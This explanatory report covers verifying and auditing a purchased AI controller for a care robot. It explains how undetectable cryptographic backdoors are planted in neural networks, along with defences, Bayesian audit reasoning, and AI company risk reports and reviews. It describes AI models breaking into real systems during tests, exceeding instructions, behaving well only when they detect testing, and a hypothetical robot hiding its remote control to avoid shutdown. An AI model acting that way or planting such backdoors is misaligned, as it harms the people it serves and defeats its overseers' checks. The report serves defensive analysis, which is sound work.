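A verifier needs an exact description of the inputs it should consider and the outputs it should forbid. The designer might begin with the statement that the lifting motors never lose power while the robot is lifting somebody, unless someone has pressed the red button or given the official stop command. Motor power is easy to express in numbers, but the absence of a stop command has to be expressed as a set of limits on the microphone signal, which is hard because those limits must cover every voice, accent and background noise. Leaving that condition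 out would make the statement false, since the official command is supposed to stop the robot.

Engineers usually settle for proving a narrower claim about small changes to a particular input. For example, they might take a recording of "bring me the tea" and prove that no slight change to the sound would cut the motors. But the planted command "blue teapot" is not a slight change to that recording, so it could still work even if the proof is correct. If a separate program turned speech into text first, the condition to be proved would be easier to write, but the proof would no longer cover mistakes in the speech recognition.

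Having a language model write the description is risky, because a proof based on a wrong description would give false assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on checking AI agents' plans, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal rules usually have the right grammar but often the wrong meaning.

The inherited fear is harder to rule out by proof, because nobody has a formula for it. The designer could specify one sign of it, such as failing to start docking within a minute of a verified order. Proving that the robot never does this would be valuable, but the proof would not cover a robot that hid the remote control before anyone could give the order.

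### A backdoor that no amount of testing will find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers a case this report has not yet considered, in which someone is trying to defeat the inspector. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The paper describes two ways to build such a backdoor, each hidden from a different kind of inspector.

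One method uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. The sender calculates a signature for each message with a secret key. Anybody can check the signature with a matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is impractical. The attacker adds such a check to the model and treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added part takes over and gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise the model works normally. In the robot, the signature could be in brightness differences too faint for people to see.

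Testing has practically no chance of finding this kind of backdoor. If each message has one valid signature among 2^256 possibilities, a random try succeeds about once in 10^77 attempts. A nearly correct signature has no effect, so a search can't improve on near misses. Watching the backdoor work doesn't help either, because each new message needs a new signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

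That remains true for an inspector who has the weights, but such an inspector might notice the signature check, which this method does not hide. The attacker also needs precise control over the input, which is easy on an online loan form but would be much harder through a camera in a dim kitchen. Goldwasser and colleagues do describe a way to make the trigger tolerate some disturbance.

Fine-tuning may not remove a hidden command. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs as before but ordinary training never changes its weights. The designer would notice if the whole controller learned nothing from the care recordings, so an attacker would do better to protect only the part that checks inputs for the attacker's signature.

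### A backdoor hidden in the weights

The other construction withstands an inspector who can read everything, but it applies only to certain kinds of network. The main example is a method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Each hidden unit calculates a cosine, and training sets only the final weights w, which combine the cosines into a score:

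score = w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here x is the input, the g's are the random weights, and the b's are random shifts. The network outputs yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative.

The attacker uses the agreed training data and method, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. They pick a secret key k and choose each g so that g·k is very close to a number ending in a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose there are three hidden units, with cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and final weights of 1, 2 and 1. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the answer is yes. Adding the key changes the score to −0.7 and the answer to no.

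To anyone without the key, the g's look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an inspector who could reliably tell the difference could also solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem researchers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof holds even if the inspector sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A weakness of this version is that anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it.

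Backdoors of this kind would limit formal verification. A hypothetical training method might produce networks that small changes to the input never fool. If an attacker could plant such a backdoor in one of them, the attacker could reverse its answer on any input with a small change, but no efficient program could tell that network from one without a backdoor. A verifier that was always fast and correct could tell them apart, so no such verifier can exist unless the cryptographic assumption is false.

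### The cryptographic assumptions after autumn 2026

Proofs of this kind rely on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several such problems or showed that they were easier than assumed.

The signature backdoor needs one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule them out. It means that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, which can still be far too long. A one-way function only has to withstand efficient attacks, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions, but whether P equals NP is still unknown.

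On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they include a signature scheme. Even if they do, an attacker could choose another scheme, because the construction works with essentially any of them.

The Fourier backdoor depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking it would be as hard as finding unusually short steps between the points of an arbitrary lattice. On 30 November Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. It works only on lattices with additional structure, so it does not undermine the assumption that the problem is hard for arbitrary ones. A panel of cryptographers that assessed the work expects the attack to improve, so later results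 are worth following.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a version for ReLU networks. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, which is like finding a group of people who all know one another in a huge and otherwise random web of acquaintances. None of the results described here concerns that problem, so the proofs still hold as of early December.

### How far the proofs reach

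A malicious trainer has to hide these backdoors deliberately. Nobody chooses random numbers to conceal an inherited fear, so the proofs give no reason to think such a fear is undetectable. It may be hard to find because networks are hard to read, but better tools can make it easier.

Poisoning the training data isn't enough to produce this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which show the model when to misbehave. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

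Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, both the attacker and the defender succeeded as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, though, and a designer whose robot has never stopped at a planted phrase has none. The argument is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and Kaneko notes that discovering whether a backdoor exists is a separate question.

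The earlier method for hiding a backdoor from someone who can inspect the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and the robot's controller has many. That limit is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method for deeper networks that works even if the inspector has unlimited computing power.

Detection becomes easier if the defender can wait for the trigger to arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker picks an honest model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the model so that it answers differently on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

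One general strategy is to train a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then compare the two models' answers to the input in question. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 0.1% chance of including a changed one, so the fresh model almost certainly learns the behaviour without the backdoor and gives a different answer to the trigger. A rarer trigger is easier to catch this way because the sample is less likely to include a changed answer. The defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

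The sample must also be large enough for the fresh model to learn the task. With unlimited computing time, the strategy works when the share of changed answers is well below 1/d, where d (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how many different patterns of answers that type of model can produce. For a big network, d is very large, and copying the robot's controller again for each suspicious command would be infeasible.

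There is a much faster test for some simple models. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. About one random input in a billion reaches any given answer that lies 30 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about one in a million gets that far. A rare exception has to lie deep in the tree, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar tests for other models, based on how a model reaches its answer.

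They also proved that no efficient defence covers every program of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that attackers can scramble programs in a particularly strong way. The positive results depend on the trigger being picked at random. If the attacker chooses it, as whoever planted "blue teapot" did, the defender may have no way to tell which of two models contains the hidden command.

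### Training a model and buying one

| Limit | If the designer trained the model | If the designer bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour does not fix values | Applies, but the designer knows the rewards and can read the weights | Applies, and is worst if the seller gives access only over the internet |
| No method works for all programs, and a full check of a large network is impractical | Applies | Applies |
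| Some backdoors are undetectable | Does not apply if the designer controlled the software and random numbers used in training | Applies |

A designer who trains the model still has to worry about poisoned data. By Kaneko's argument, poisoned data can't install a cryptographic secret, but it could install a trigger phrase that nobody thinks to test. The designer also has to trust the training software. A compromised random number generator could plant the Fourier backdoor in an honest company's model, and a compromised compiler like Thompson's could insert that generator without leaving a trace in the source code.

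Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a safeguard for training a model on rented computing power. The customer supplies the random numbers, and the company doing the training proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training on the agreed data. This takes considerably more computation than training alone, and it doesn't help when the seller also designs the training method, because the customer then has no agreed method to check against. They also describe adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which can stop a small trigger from working. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

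The care robot's designer bought one model and trained it further, so the designer faces a buyer's limits in checking anything the seller did. If the seller was skilled enough, no inspection of the finished weights can rule out a backdoor. Some methods remove backdoors without finding them, but their guarantees hold only for much simpler models. The designer can avoid this limit by training a controller from scratch, though few companies could afford to. Alternatively, the designer can reduce the harm a backdoor could do by keeping the filter on the motors outside the network.

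## Putting the evidence together

No audit can rule out every hidden directive in a bought controller, so the designer has to work out how much each clean result lowers the probability that one is present. The calculation requires three numbers: the probability of a hidden directive before the audit, the share of compromised controllers that the audit flags, and the share of sound controllers that it flags by mistake.

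### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the designer estimates a 1% chance of a hidden directive before the audit, and the audit flags 80% of controllers that have one and 10% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 such controllers, on average 100 have a hidden directive and 9,900 do not. The audit passes 20 of the 100 and 8,910 of the 9,900, so 20 of the 8,930 controllers that pass, or about 0.22%, have a hidden directive.

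The same calculation works for any audit:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of compromised controllers that pass ÷ share of sound controllers that pass)

Here the odds that a controller is compromised start at 1 to 99, and the clean result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A second, independent audit with the same success rates would pass 4 of the remaining 20 compromised controllers and 8,019 of the sound ones, so a controller that passed both audits would have about a 0.05% chance of being compromised.

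All the designer's care robots run the same weights, so either all of them have the command to freeze at "blue teapot" or none does. The 0.22% is the chance that they all have it, not a prediction that 22 in every 10,000 robots will freeze.

The first audit would flag 80 compromised controllers and 990 sound ones, so a flagged controller has only a 7.5% chance of being compromised. But the designer can't dismiss a flag by repeating the audit until the robot passes. After one flag and one independent clean result, the chance is still about 1.8%, higher than before either audit.

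### Audits that miss the same things

| Evidence | Chance of a hidden directive |
|---|---|
| No audit yet | 1% |
| One clean audit | 0.22% |
| Two clean, independent audits | 0.05% |
| Two clean audits with the same blind spots | About 0.22% |
| One clean audit, if the directive is so well hidden that it flags only 10% of compromised controllers | 1% |

Two audits can have the same blind spots even if different companies carry them out. Both teams might use the same list of household phrases, or the robot might recognise both audits as tests. The second team would then pass nearly every compromised controller that the first team passed, so its result would add almost no evidence that the controller is safe.

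When a directive is well hidden, the audit flags 10% of compromised controllers and 10% of sound ones. A clean result is then equally likely whether or not the controller is compromised, so the chance that it is compromised stays at 1%.

The designer won't know how well an attacker has hidden a directive. Suppose half of all hidden directives are crude, so the audit flags 80% of them, and half are so well hidden that it flags only 10%. One clean result lowers the overall chance of a hidden directive from 1% to 0.61%, and a second lowers it to 0.53%. However many times the robot passes, the chance never falls below 0.5%, because the audit can rule out only the crude directives. The designer would learn more from a different kind of check, such as tracing the training data, than from a third audit.

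The 80% detection rate is uncertain too. The designer can estimate it with a blind trial like those described earlier, in which detection rates ranged from zero to 100%. If auditors found eight of ten planted commands, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. A clean result would then leave a 0.03% to 0.62% chance of a hidden command, even if every real command were like the planted ones.

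The 1% starting figure is a judgement about who could have planted a command and why they might have. A designer who started at 10% would end at 2.4% after one clean audit, and one who started at 0.1% would end at 0.02%. The audit lowers both estimates, but the two designers would still disagree.

### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that assesses, among other dangers, the chance of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The report covers models including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally.

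Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, explains that Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, which include sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of later models.

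For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three parts:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The designer can also use this formula. Suppose a television broadcast carried the planted phrase into every home while 50 of the 10,000 robots were lifting someone. With a 0.22% chance that the command exists, the expected number of people dropped is 0.0022 × 50, or about 0.11. If the filter between the network and the motors prevented 90% of those falls, the expected number would be about 0.011.

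Anthropic's main claim about undiscovered problems is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it.

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgement from it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely | Anthropic trained earlier, less capable models in similar ways and found nothing of the kind |
| Adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice |
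| The specific training process | Somewhat unlikely | Misalignment that appeared in use would probably have appeared during training too |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Audits and trial use inside the company gave it many chances to show |

None of these judgements is as strong as "very unlikely", so the claim depends on the support they provide together. That support is much stronger than any one judgement provides only if they would fail for different reasons. Much of the argument, however, relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't plan or act against the company without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. If they could, the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment might both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail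 in that case, and the report's limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

Tests on systems deliberately trained to be misaligned have the same weakness as the designer's blind trials, because planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that develops naturally.

Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but doubts that the split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is useful. The context might be any situation where the model is confident it isn't being tested. Such a model could behave well in every audit and badly almost everywhere else, and its misalignment could still count as context-dependent under Anthropic's definitions. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment and claims only that the expected harm from it is low.

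A fear of shutdown that affected the robot in every home would count as pervasive under these definitions, but the "blue teapot" command would not. Because somebody planted the command, it would come under a separate claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to put a capable backdoor into a model without its training process exposing it, and that few people would have a reason to try.

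This argument is much weaker for the care robot. Anthropic runs its own training, but the robot's designer never saw the seller's training. Someone might also plant a stop command for ordinary commercial reasons, such as to make the robots fail after an independent repair, as the locks on the Polish trains did. Finally, Anthropic's assessment is about catastrophes, so a robot that dropped one person would barely affect it.

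### Why the rating rose to low

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

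Anthropic still thought its individual claims together pointed to a very low risk from naturally emerging misalignment, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of the argument as a whole. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice and points out that Anthropic would have had to make it anyway, because it rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low rather than very low.

A small doubt about an argument can matter more than the number the argument produces. Suppose two clean audits have lowered the designer's estimate to 0.05%, but there is a 5% chance that both audits were worthless. Allowing for that possibility doubles the estimate to about 0.1%.

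Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents gave it reason for this kind of doubt. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration mistake had given them internet access. It had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

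Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first, although a Claude model was again judging the behaviour of Claude models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems, so the incidents were not evidence of an unknown fear or secret goal. But Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to notice subtle misalignment when it had failed to notice that so many test runs had internet access.

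When Anthropic issued the risk report in August, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. New evidence could make the designer's safety argument out of date just as quickly.

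### METR's review

METR published a review of Anthropic's misalignment argument on 20 October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology.

The October review provides fairly weak independent confirmation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they did not check the evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

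METR has had better access at other times. It received unredacted drafts and other material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. That review covers a different part of the August report, about AI systems speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

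An evaluator's good access doesn't necessarily help outside readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, gives separate scores for the information provided, the rigour of the reasoning and METR's agreement with the conclusion. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The designer should ask an outside auditor for the same three judgements, because "we agree that the robot is safe" could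 mean that the auditor tested the robot thoroughly or just that the auditor saw nothing wrong in the paperwork.

### Safety cases and outside audits

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now reviews each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. That August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

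The care robot could go through similar stages, from simulation to a laboratory with weighted dummies, then a few supervised homes, and finally general sale. Each stage needs its own safety case, because a freeze that only damages a dummy in the laboratory could injure somebody at home.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under voluntary commitments they made at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits could eventually help a designer who buys from one of the six companies, but a general audit would probably not include a search for a phrase that stops a care robot.

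### What the designer should record

The designer should write down the starting estimate and the reasons for it before seeing any results. Otherwise, the designer would be tempted to choose a figure that makes the final answer look acceptable.

The record of each check should give the exact version of the weights, firmware and settings tested. It should also state who ran the check, what access they had, which inputs they tried, and how many planted commands and clean copies the same method classified correctly in a blind trial. A separate note should list what the checks share, such as a simulator or an AI auditor, because treating such checks as independent makes the calculation too optimistic.

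The designer should keep the original recordings as well as the conclusions. Anthropic could search its transcripts again because it still had them.

The record should also show that each check actually ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off in one setting for eleven months. The designer can catch this kind of failure by regularly feeding the robot's monitor a recording that should set off an alarm. If no alarm sounds, the designer can't rely on any clean results since the monitor last passed this test.

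The final statement should include its assumptions. For example, the designer might write, "We put the chance of a hidden stop command at about 0.2%, assuming it is no better hidden than the ones in our trial." Without that assumption, the designer would be claiming much more than the evidence supports.

### When to check again

An audit applies only to the version of the robot that the auditors examined. Suppose earlier checks have reduced the estimate to 0.05%, and the designer then trains the controller on new recordings with a 0.5% chance of containing a planted command. The estimate rises to about 0.55%, however good the earlier checks were. If a new audit with the original success rates found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 0.12%.

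| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The seller supplies new weights | The training records, the data, the network's behaviour and its internal activity |
| The designer adds care recordings | The new data, shutdown behaviour, and differences between the old and new weights |
| The robot gets a new processor or microphone | The firmware, the stop button, and a sample of behaviour tests on the new hardware |
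| The robot connects to a new app or smart speaker | Who can now send it words, images or commands |
| A robot stops or refuses an order without explanation | That robot's recordings, then the estimate for the whole fleet |

OpenAI's governance framework has similar triggers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must update the framework when a model's capabilities change materially or new connections raise the risk, and must review it at least once every 12 months. Anthropic issues its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). A yearly review would be a sensible minimum for the care robot even if its software never changed, because researchers may have found better detection methods by then, and the designer can try them on the saved weights.

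### Grounds for not selling the robot

Before the audits begin, the designer should decide which findings would stop the sale. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying its most capable models until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A rule like that leaves a lot of room for argument when a launch date is close. The designer's rules should be specific enough for somebody outside the company to tell whether the robot has broken them.

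A confirmed trigger phrase should stop the sale even if retraining seems to remove it. Whoever planted one command had the opportunity to plant another, so the designer should replace the controller or at least start the estimate again from a much higher figure. An unexplained stop in the middle of a lift should also delay the sale until somebody finds the cause. So should any attempt by the robot to disable its stop button or hide the remote control.

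An occasional delay in powering down is less serious if the red button always works. The designer might accept a small rate of delay after a clear order, but should set the limit in advance and count every delay against it. If the network can prevent the button from working, the robot isn't ready to sell.

Poor evidence can also be a reason not to sell. If the seller won't provide training records and the auditors miss most of the commands planted in a blind trial, a clean audit barely changes the starting estimate. The case for selling the robot would then depend almost entirely on the filter between the network and the motors. If the designer can't show that the filter works while the robot is lifting a person, they could still sell a version that only fetches and carries objects, since freezing while holding a cup is much less dangerous than freezing while holding a person.
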